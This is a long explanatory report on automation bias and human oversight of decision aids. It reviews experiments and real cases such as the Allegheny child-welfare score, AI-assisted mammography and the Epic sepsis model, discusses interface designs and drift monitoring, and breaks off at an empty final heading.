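### Students on a simulated spacecraft

Psychologists in Berlin measured some of these steps with AutoCAMS, a simulation of the equipment that keeps the air in a space cabin breathable. When a valve or sensor fails, an alarm comes on and an aid displays a diagnosis, and the participant then orders a repair. Tank levels and gas flows stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds, so the log of clicks shows which data each person opened. Participants also keep up with two small side tasks.

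For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students on this task and warned all of them that the aid could fail. In the test, the aid displayed 11 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 23 students, 74 percent ordered the wrong repair. Most of these students had not opened all the readings they needed to prove the aid wrong, but a fifth had. During the first nine faults, the students who later caught the error had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it.

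In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran a similar test with 56 students, 14 of whom worked without an aid. The other 42 received 18 correct diagnoses from the aid and then a wrong one, which 18 students (43 percent) accepted. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not too hard to diagnose.

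Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the data they needed. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

To find out what such students had taken in, the researchers tested another 88 and stopped the simulation as soon as each had responded to the wrong diagnosis. Eleven had accepted it. Six had skipped some of the necessary readings, four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and one knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the display had shown a much lower one. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Four people is a small sample, but the result fits the first experiment. A record that a reviewer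 opened a file is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked it.

The aid still helped on the whole. Students without it diagnosed about 91 percent of faults correctly, and students with a correct diagnosis in front of them got nearly 100 percent. If the aid is wrong in a share e of cases and 43 percent of people accept its errors, their accuracy is:

(1 − e) × 1 + e × 0.57 = 1 − 0.43e

This falls to 0.91 when e is about 0.21. On these figures, people do better with the aid when it is wrong less than about one time in five. The calculation assumes people would check no more carefully if errors were common, which is probably too pessimistic.

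### Meeting failures in training

Half of the 88 students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct ones before then. It made no significant difference whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times just before this final error. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early error gradually reported more trust in the aid as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they still opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for students who had not seen an early error.

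Meeting failures in training seems to help people catch only the kind of failure they met. In the 2008 experiment, half of the students met two faults in training that set off no alarm. In the test, 18 percent of them failed to notice the first silent fault in time, compared with 80 percent of those who had only heard that failures might occur. The two groups did about equally well on the second silent fault, presumably because everybody had now met one. But this training made no difference to how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no more checking when the aid was silent. Training doctors with examples of wrong drug names may therefore not make them more likely to check weights.

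Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The later result for the 88 students suggests that their conclusion was too pessimistic, at least about the effect of experiencing a failure directly. However, the second failure came within about two hours of the first, and a hospital would need the effect to last for months.

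### The child-welfare scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a fault in an aid that was affecting real families, whereas students in a laboratory know that nobody will be harmed.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that searches county records on the family and displays a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being removed from home is 18 or more, the tool also displays a "mandatory" flag, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

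Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. A zero would pass most written rules because it is a valid entry. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores and found that most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases with a mandatory flag | 66% |
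| Cases with a mandatory flag that should not have had one | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, right or too high | about 30% |

Screeners followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, but the difference was modest for the mandatory flags. They overrode 43 percent of the wrong flags and 34 percent of all flags. Some overrides of correct flags were probably sensible, because the score is only one consideration and the county can't investigate everything.

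The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Screeners investigated these cases about twice as often as others with the same displayed score. More than half of these investigations led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15 percent of investigations in the other cases. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, screeners investigated the highest-risk cases about as often as when the flag appeared correctly.

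The screeners could do this because they also had the call itself and the county's data system, which they could search directly and which still held the correct history. The error arose between the database and the model, so it did not affect what screeners read in the database. If the database entries had been wrong, both the score and the screener's own reading would have been wrong, and only the call would have been independent of the error. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who had always had a score would do as well.

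A screener who ignored the score and decided from the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern without noticing any bad inputs. The screeners did not ignore the tool altogether, since the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after it was introduced. But that rise is a little puzzling if they investigated such cases equally often whether the displayed score was high or low. Perhaps they learned from the tool which parts of a family's history to look at, or something else changed in the office.

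The tool displayed only the score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have found the fault if they had seen the inputs, which implies that the screeners did not find it. Screeners avoided some bad decisions about individual families, but the queries kept returning zeros.

People may also correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but follow mistakenly lenient ones.

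### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical experiments have produced much worse results. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had made the ratings up. The first 10 were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of images that the radiologists rated correctly:

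| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers are alarming, but they do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the researchers did not test the radiologists without the AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. If the inexperienced group would, hypothetically, have rated 60 percent of the images correctly on their own, then correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. A wrong rating is also not always a missed cancer, since the scale has several steps.

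A later experiment examined cancer detection and tracked the readers' eye movements. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers typically found 71 percent of cancers, but only 39 percent when the AI had wrongly marked the image as clear. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, apparently because the AI's suggestion left them no reason to search for evidence that was on the screen.

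*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

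| Measure | Correct advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The unadjusted reasoning score fell by 11.6 points. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did no harm in the three cases without them, the score fell by about 23 points in the cases with errors. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of the participants used it. Like the mammography experiment, the trial had no group without AI, so it compares faulty advice with correct advice, not with the doctors' unaided work.

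A 2021 psychiatric experiment, described in *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data-protection authority, did include that comparison. Clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients with or without an algorithm's recommendation. The two groups did about equally well overall, but when the recommendation was wrong, the clinicians who saw it did worse than those who had none. The harm from wrong recommendations cancelled out the benefit of correct ones.

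Some of the effect may have nothing to do with machines. In another study that Barot describes, doctors received advice that was all written by people but labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person. Bad advice made their diagnoses worse whichever label it had. The more expert doctors gave lower ratings to the advice labelled as AI, but it still influenced them.

Results from 2026 are similar. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent when it did not, and that their confidence did not vary with the aid's accuracy.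 *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design of the Pakistani trial with a newer version of ChatGPT and found that warnings displayed next to the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

Reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. The nurse study contrasts its result with that of a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied on an AI's advice more when it was right but mostly kept to their own opinion. Medical Economics cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. A hospital could get its doctors to catch more errors just by making them distrust the aid, but they would also overrule more correct advice.

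### Why the results differ

The conclusions of these studies differ more than their results do. De-Arteaga and colleagues present the screeners as a success for human review, although they went along with 57 percent of the wrong mandatory flags. Manzey and colleagues took their first experiment as clear evidence of automation bias, after 43 percent of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis. The comparison is rough, since many of the wrongly flagged families may have deserved an investigation anyway, but it suggests that both groups caught some errors and missed many.

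| Study | Evidence apart from the aid's output | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | live readings, hidden until clicked | 1 of 12 diagnoses |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | live readings, hidden until clicked | 1 of 19 diagnoses |
| Dratsch and colleagues | the mammogram | 12 of 50 |
| Qazi and colleagues | the written case and ordinary references | 3 of 6 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | the phone call and the family's full records | some, mostly small errors |

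The doctors in Pakistan did badly even with an aid that was wrong half the time, so the rarity of errors does not explain the pattern. Whether people find out about the errors may matter more. A student who ordered the wrong repair saw that the warning light stayed red. The doctors and radiologists presumably got no such signal between cases, and in ordinary work a doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

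Time pressure matters somewhat. Barot cites research in which people with very little time to decide stayed close to the algorithm's suggestion, and the students with an aid ordered the correct repair an average of 20 to 30 seconds after the alarm. But the doctors averaged twelve and a half minutes per case, so having more time doesn't guarantee that people will check.

How independent evidence reaches the reviewer probably explains more. All the reviewers in the table had something to compare with the output, but the students had to look for it, with an answer already on the screen. The screeners had to take the call to do their job, so they heard some of the independent evidence whether or not they doubted the score. This can't be the whole explanation, because Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft even though they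 could feel the aircraft behaving differently.

Only the child-welfare study involved false inputs. In the spacecraft simulation and the mammography experiment, the data were correct and the aid's conclusion was wrong, so a careful person could see on the screen that the two conflicted. An outdated weight is harder to catch, because the dose of 350 mg matches the 70 kg in the chart. Reviewers who see only the chart and the dose would probably catch fewer errors of this kind than the experiments suggest.

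### Green's critique and a reply

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies ask of them, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

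Suppose a benefits office is considering a tool that gets 40 of every 1,000 decisions wrong (an invented figure). The office would refuse to use it unsupervised, but agrees once the vendor adds a reviewer to approve each decision. If the reviewer catches 57 percent of the errors, as the students did, about 17 of every 1,000 decisions will still be wrong, though the office may have expected almost none. Without the promise of a reviewer, the office might not have bought the tool, and those 17 people would have had their cases decided some other way.

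Human reviewers sometimes barely check the inputs they receive. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. Bank employees formally made the lending decisions, but according to Barot they never contested the scores, so the court treated the scoring as an automated decision.

Some human checks measurably work. The screeners caught many cases whose scores were too low, and more than half of the students noticed the wrong diagnosis. Both systems would have done worse without the reviewer, so the fact that reviewers are imperfect is not enough reason to automate a decision.

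The child-welfare study is a weaker answer to Green, who wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. The study is the kind of evidence he asks for, but the researchers could collect it only because the tool happened to break and the county was open about it. It is also little evidence of how a bank employee who sees a score and a button would do, because it covers experienced screeners who had a phone call and a searchable database to draw on. An office that wants to rely on its reviewers can't know whether they are a safeguard until it finds out how many errors they catch, which it could do, for instance, by slipping in test cases with known mistakes.

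## Interfaces that help reviewers check inputs and effects

The child-welfare screeners heard some of the evidence on the phone whether or not they doubted the score. Designers can try to achieve the same effect on a screen by putting evidence where reviewers will see it or by requiring them to do something before accepting the output. Researchers have tested some of these designs, and others are only proposals.

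### Marks for source, age and quality

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when somebody recorded it and how it changed afterwards. A dosing aid could display it beside the dose. Instead of "350 mg", the doctor would see:

350 mg, for a weight of 70 kg (ward scale, 4 months ago)

A quality mark could show whether somebody measured the weight, the patient reported it, or software filled it in. The aid could also show how much an error in the weight would change the dose, which would help the doctor decide whether to weigh the patient again. At 5 mg per kilogram, for example, each 10 kg of error changes the dose by 50 mg.

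The marks can also be wrong. If a nurse copies the old weight into today's chart, the software may stamp it with today's date, so the aid needs to know when the patient was weighed, not when the weight was entered. The marks may also fail to show that a weight was forged.

A general accuracy figure, such as "right 95 percent of the time", is of limited use to reviewers. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that accuracy measured on one dataset is an unreliable guide when new cases differ from the training data.

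Reviewers may also ignore what the screen shows them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had failed to recognise the key ingredient. In the two simplest designs, the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could compare the list with the photograph and see that, for example, the rice was missing. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs picked the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people with no AI.

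The participants were online workers with little at stake, and a doctor might check more carefully. Still, the screen showed the faulty input next to a picture that contradicted it, and hardly anyone used the discrepancy. Reviewers could easily overlook a small grey date beside a dose, too.

### Pointing out the unusual input

Designers often propose showing reviewers how a model reaches its output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula. The simpler version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

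One of the last apartments in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so the model's price was much too high. People who could see the simpler formula were better at predicting the model's prices. But people who saw a formula corrected the price of this apartment less than people who saw none. The second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

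The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, half of the participants saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. These participants moved further from the model's price, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

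This is probably the most encouraging result for designers of these screens, because the remedy was only a two-sentence message. But the researchers chose the unusual apartments themselves, so the message was never a false alarm. A working aid would need a detector to trigger the message, and when bad inputs are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong. The apartments were also unusual but accurately described. A weight of 70 kg recorded four months ago looks ordinary, so only a check of its date would trigger the message.

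The researchers used the formula to work out which apartments the model would misprice. Showing a model's workings may help people who test an aid more than people who use it.

Reviewers don't reliably become more careful on their own when the data change. Chiang and Yin reported in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) that lay people without special instructions relied on a model more when the cases differed from its training data. This may be because people also find unfamiliar cases harder and so feel a greater need for help.

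### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person stop and think at the moment of decision. Buçinca's team tried three with the meal photographs. In one, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

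| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those questions. Over all questions, forcing made almost no difference. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so it is possible to work out roughly how people did when it was right:

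Shown at once: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72 percent

Forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67 percent

People gained 19 points on questions where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 where it was right. With three right suggestions for every wrong one, the two effects nearly cancel. On these figures, forcing raises the total number of right answers only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The 5-point loss may be due to chance, though. In medicine, accepting a wrong dose also usually matters more than hesitating longer over a right one.

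Choosing first did not work significantly better than waiting or clicking. The third apartment experiment offers a hint in its favour. People estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula did no worse on the odd apartments than those who didn't.

Reviewers who decide before seeing the aid's output can avoid being swayed by it, but they can still be misled by an error in the record. A doctor who calculates the dose from a chart with the wrong weight will also multiply 70 by 5 and get 350 mg, and the aid's answer will seem to confirm the result. Participants in the meal experiment had a photograph that was unaffected by the AI's mistake. The doctor can check the patient in the same way, so it would be useful for the interface to require a look at the patient or at the date of the weighing.

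Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but did not like them significantly less. Across all the designs with AI, participants who liked and trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that buys the aid its doctors like most in a demonstration could therefore choose badly.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the right replacement rose from 2 to 11 percent among these people, but only from 3 to 6 percent among the others. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, so the evidence is mixed.

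### Warnings, responsibility and summary scores

Organisations often rely on the cheaper measure of telling reviewers that the system makes mistakes or that the reviewers are responsible for the decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tried both messages with 93 people, mostly students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants picked five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening further pages.

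| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Correct picks of 5, first job | Correct picks of 5, second job | Own rating of decisions, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Notice of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.16 |

People who got the warning opened nearly twice as many detailed pages for the first job as those given basic instructions, and they rated their decisions more highly. But they did not pick significantly more of the right applicants. Part of the higher rating simply reflects the extra checking, since the questionnaire asked about that too. Even so, the warning is a doubtful safeguard if it makes people more satisfied with their decisions but no more accurate.

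The notice of responsibility cited European data-protection law and told participants that they would have to explain their reasoning. It had no significant effect on checking or on picks. But *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites an older experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, though other kinds of accountability did not help. Perhaps people check more when they expect their mistakes to be counted than when they expect to explain their reasoning.

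Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much the dashboard summarised. Some participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score spent less time on the first screen (106 seconds against 181 for the first job), but they opened about as many other pages as the other group and picked as many of the right applicants. These results give little support to the paper's recommendation to summarise the data less, but the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit because each group was small and most people already picked at least four of the five right applicants.

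### Defeaters and reflection machines

A defeater is information that gives a reviewer a reason to doubt a particular output. The term comes from the theory of knowledge, which distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater, such as a note that the patient's weight was measured four months ago, weakens the grounds for the output. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output itself is wrong, such as a pharmacy record showing that another clinic weighed the patient last week and prescribed 250 mg.

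Jovchevski and colleagues want designers to build defeaters into decision aids, and they prefer the rebutting kind because it counts directly against the output. In their example, an aid diagnoses one condition from a scan, and the screen also shows laboratory results that fit a different condition. Their preference seems less convincing for stale records, because a rebutting defeater needs a second source, which often doesn't exist, while an undercutting one may need only the record's date.

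The Dutch tax agency's system for checking childcare benefit applications shows the harm that a lack of defeaters can cause. Its algorithm labelled some applications as possible fraud and wrongly labelled many people with dual nationality. At the first stage, officials saw the label but no reasons for it. A rebutting defeater might have been a record that the applicant had lived and paid taxes at the stated address for years. An undercutting defeater might have been a test showing that the label would disappear if the applicant had only Dutch nationality.

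Evidence against a conclusion has to appear where the reviewer is looking. The crew of the USS Vincennes had data showing that the approaching aircraft was climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending. But those data were on screens far from the one the crew used to track the aircraft.

A reflection machine gives the reviewer questions instead of advice. For the dose of 350 mg, it might show "When was the patient last weighed?" or "What would have to be true for this dose to be wrong?" Such software could also point out inconsistent data or an atypical patient. Language models make it easier to build because they can respond to what the reviewer writes.

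Jovchevski and colleagues argue for reflection machines but did not test them, and they discuss several objections:

- There may be no time for questions when a decision takes seconds.
- Reviewers may learn to type whatever makes the questions go away. The proposed remedy is to vary the questions and follow up on the substance of the answers.
- Over months of use, the reviewer and the language model may adapt to each other and settle into easy exchanges.
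- The machine may ask about the wrong thing. Their reply is that a machine that only asks questions states no facts, so it gives people less to defer to.

The last reply is only partly convincing. A question about the patient's kidneys draws attention away from the weight, and without a question about the weight, a reviewer may assume it is fine.

Defeaters have better experimental support than reflection machines, because the experiment with the red message about the bathrooms in effect tested an undercutting defeater. The 2026 trial of warnings beside ChatGPT's advice is also encouraging.

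### Consequences and evidence on both sides

The recommendation itself may cause some of the trouble. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five percent of pilots using this checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional one. They also cite a review that found automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis.

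An aid could therefore show the options without choosing one. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, it would show the risk of death at home beside the risk under usual care, whereas a risk score gives only the second. If nobody has estimated the risk at home, the screen should show "not known", because a doctor could read an empty space as "no effect". It should also mark later effects as "not known" when nobody has estimated them, such as a hospital losing its water supply after an attack on a power station.

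A display of evidence for and against each option would show information that the usual drug warning omits. For an antibiotic prescribed with warfarin, it could list the risk of bleeding and the date of the last clotting test on one side, and the seriousness of the infection and the lack of a better drug on the other.

A display with two columns of equal length can make a weak case look as strong as a good one, and software that has to fill both columns will do so even when the case is weak. More information can also make people worse at the task. In the first two apartment experiments, participants shown the longest formula, with eight features, made the least accurate estimates of any group given a model. The case for these displays is reasonable but indirect, since neither the apartment experiments nor the flight-simulator study tested one.

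### Time, annoyance and ignored warnings

In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on those answers, or to settle borderline cases. Faas and colleagues turned preferences like these into twelve design considerations, which reflect what reviewers want and may not help them catch errors.

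A doctor who approves 60 orders a day would lose half an hour to a 30-second wait on each one. If the wait applied only to orders with an old or doubtful weight, say three a day, the doctor would lose only 90 seconds.

Warning fatigue sets in when people stop reading warnings because most of them lead to nothing. A children's hospital feared this when it set limits for its weight alerts. Suppose a ward has 10 harmful stale weights a week, and doctors read fewer warnings when there are more of them (invented figures):

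| Rule | Warnings a week | Harmful weights flagged | Share of warnings read | Harmful weights noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn if older than a day | 200 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Warn if older than a month | 20 | 7 | 80% | 5.6 |

The stricter rule finds every harmful weight, but the doctors notice fewer of them. A vendor that fears blame for a missing warning still has a strong reason to choose the stricter rule.

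A hospital can look for fatigue by counting how often staff override warnings, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing which warnings were right. The child-welfare screeners went along with most of the wrong flags, even though their override rate of 34 percent could suggest healthy independence.

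## Monitoring decision aids in use

Overrides are one of several signals a hospital can watch once an aid is in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person checks single outputs, from systemic oversight, which covers totals over days or weeks. Totals can expose faults that are invisible in any one case. A single zero from the child-welfare tool's faulty queries looked ordinary, but a weekly count might have shown far too many zeros.

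| Signal | When it arrives | Example for a dosing aid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | at once | average recorded weight | wrong weights can look normal |
| Outputs | at once | number of warnings a day | also changes when the patients change |
| Overrides | minutes to hours | share of doses that doctors change | doctors accept wrong doses and change right ones |
| Outcomes | days to months | bleeding, deaths | depend on the treatment as well as the aid |

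The quickest signals are the least direct evidence of harm. Overrides, for example, appear fairly soon but need interpreting. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a blood-pressure alert that doctors overrode more than half the time. They usually said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, so most had apparently read the advice and had a sensible reason to wait.

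### The population stability index

Drift is a change over time in the data an aid receives, or in how those data relate to outcomes. Companies most often measure changes in the data with the population stability index (PSI), which compares each category's share of cases now with its share in an earlier period:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose a hospital's patients used to be 50 percent women and 50 percent men, and are now 70 percent women and 30 percent men:

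(0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

By convention, an index value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means action is needed. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of quality measures for medical data, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2 instead. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) points out that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the index also varies by chance, especially in small samples. The remedy is to multiply the index by nm ÷ (n + m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With two categories and no real change, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time.

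- With 20 patients in each period, 10 × 0.17 = 1.7, so the shift could easily be chance.
- With 1,000 patients in each period, 500 × 0.17 = 85, so the shift is certainly real.

With 1,000 patients in each period, even an index of 0.008 would pass the test, though a change that small would rarely matter.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one rare category can dominate the index and set off false alarms. For example, a category that grows from 0.5 to 8 percent of cases adds 0.21 to the index by itself, more than the whole shift from 50/50 to 70/30. If the category had no cases before, the formula divides by zero. Ba describes two common workarounds, counting that term as zero or merging categories, and recommends a related measure that can handle zeros. Either workaround could hide a drug that suddenly appears under a new code.

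Even a correctly calculated index measures only how much the mix of data has changed. If the hospital has more female patients because it opened a maternity ward, the shift is harmless as long as the dosing rule works equally well for them. But if a software error gives each patient the weight of the next patient on the list, the hospital's overall distribution of weights stays the same, so the index is zero even though nearly every dose is wrong. The index would also miss a change of supplier that made each tablet twice as strong. Lee's tests on supply-chain data had a similar limitation, since they detected changes but didn't measure how much damage the changes did.

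### Reminders that stopped appearing

Counting an aid's outputs is simpler than measuring drift and can expose faults that no reviewer would see. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One involved amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid gland. The software reminded the doctor to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. The rule identified amiodarone by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

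The fault lasted for more than three years. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients would not have triggered a reminder in their first year on the drug anyway. After that, the number of reminders declined slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new code.

Wright found the fault by accident in February 2013, while demonstrating the software to outsiders. The reminder failed to appear for several test patients, and the hospital fixed the rule the next day. Using alert counts from periods when the reminder worked, the researchers estimated that it should have appeared 33,293 times during the fault. It appeared 23,519 times, which was 9,774 (29 percent) fewer than expected. Fewer than 9,774 patients missed a reminder, because the same reminder can appear repeatedly for one patient.

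A monitor that compared each week with the week before would probably have missed such a gradual decline. The number of reminders per patient on amiodarone would have been a better signal, but only if the monitor counted patients under both codes. A monitor that looked only for code 40, as the aid did, would have had the same fault.

The accident led the team to graph all 201 active alerts, and they immediately noticed a gap in the reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires. These reminders had dwindled and then stopped in 2009, and they had resumed in 2011. Reminders for children of one, three and four had continued normally. Somebody had apparently edited the wrong rule and added conditions on sex and smoking status without filling in any values, so no child could meet them. The change log had no entry for the edit, and the team had to restore old backup tapes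 to work out what had happened. They estimated that 176,708 reminders were missing over 850 days, about 208 a day. A daily check for alerts whose count had dropped to zero would have caught the fault soon after the reminders stopped.

The other two failures produced too many alerts, and users complained almost at once. After a software upgrade, the system displayed 1.24 million alerts when about 381,000 were expected. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy included suggestions for a mammogram and a cervical smear. Users are less likely to report missing alerts because nothing appears on the screen to prompt a complaint.

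Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software. Twenty-seven had experienced such malfunctions. Twenty-four had learned of them from users and only six from reports on how the alerts were performing. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey does not establish how common the malfunctions are. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems.

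### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100.

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in an external validation, a test on patients from a hospital that had not supplied the training data. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the study in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The model issued alerts in roughly 6,900 stays, and only about 12 percent of those involved sepsis.

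Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled later outside tests and got 0.65. Some of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a Michigan researcher said Epic had relied on billing codes, which the research team considered too imprecise.

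#### The surge in alerts

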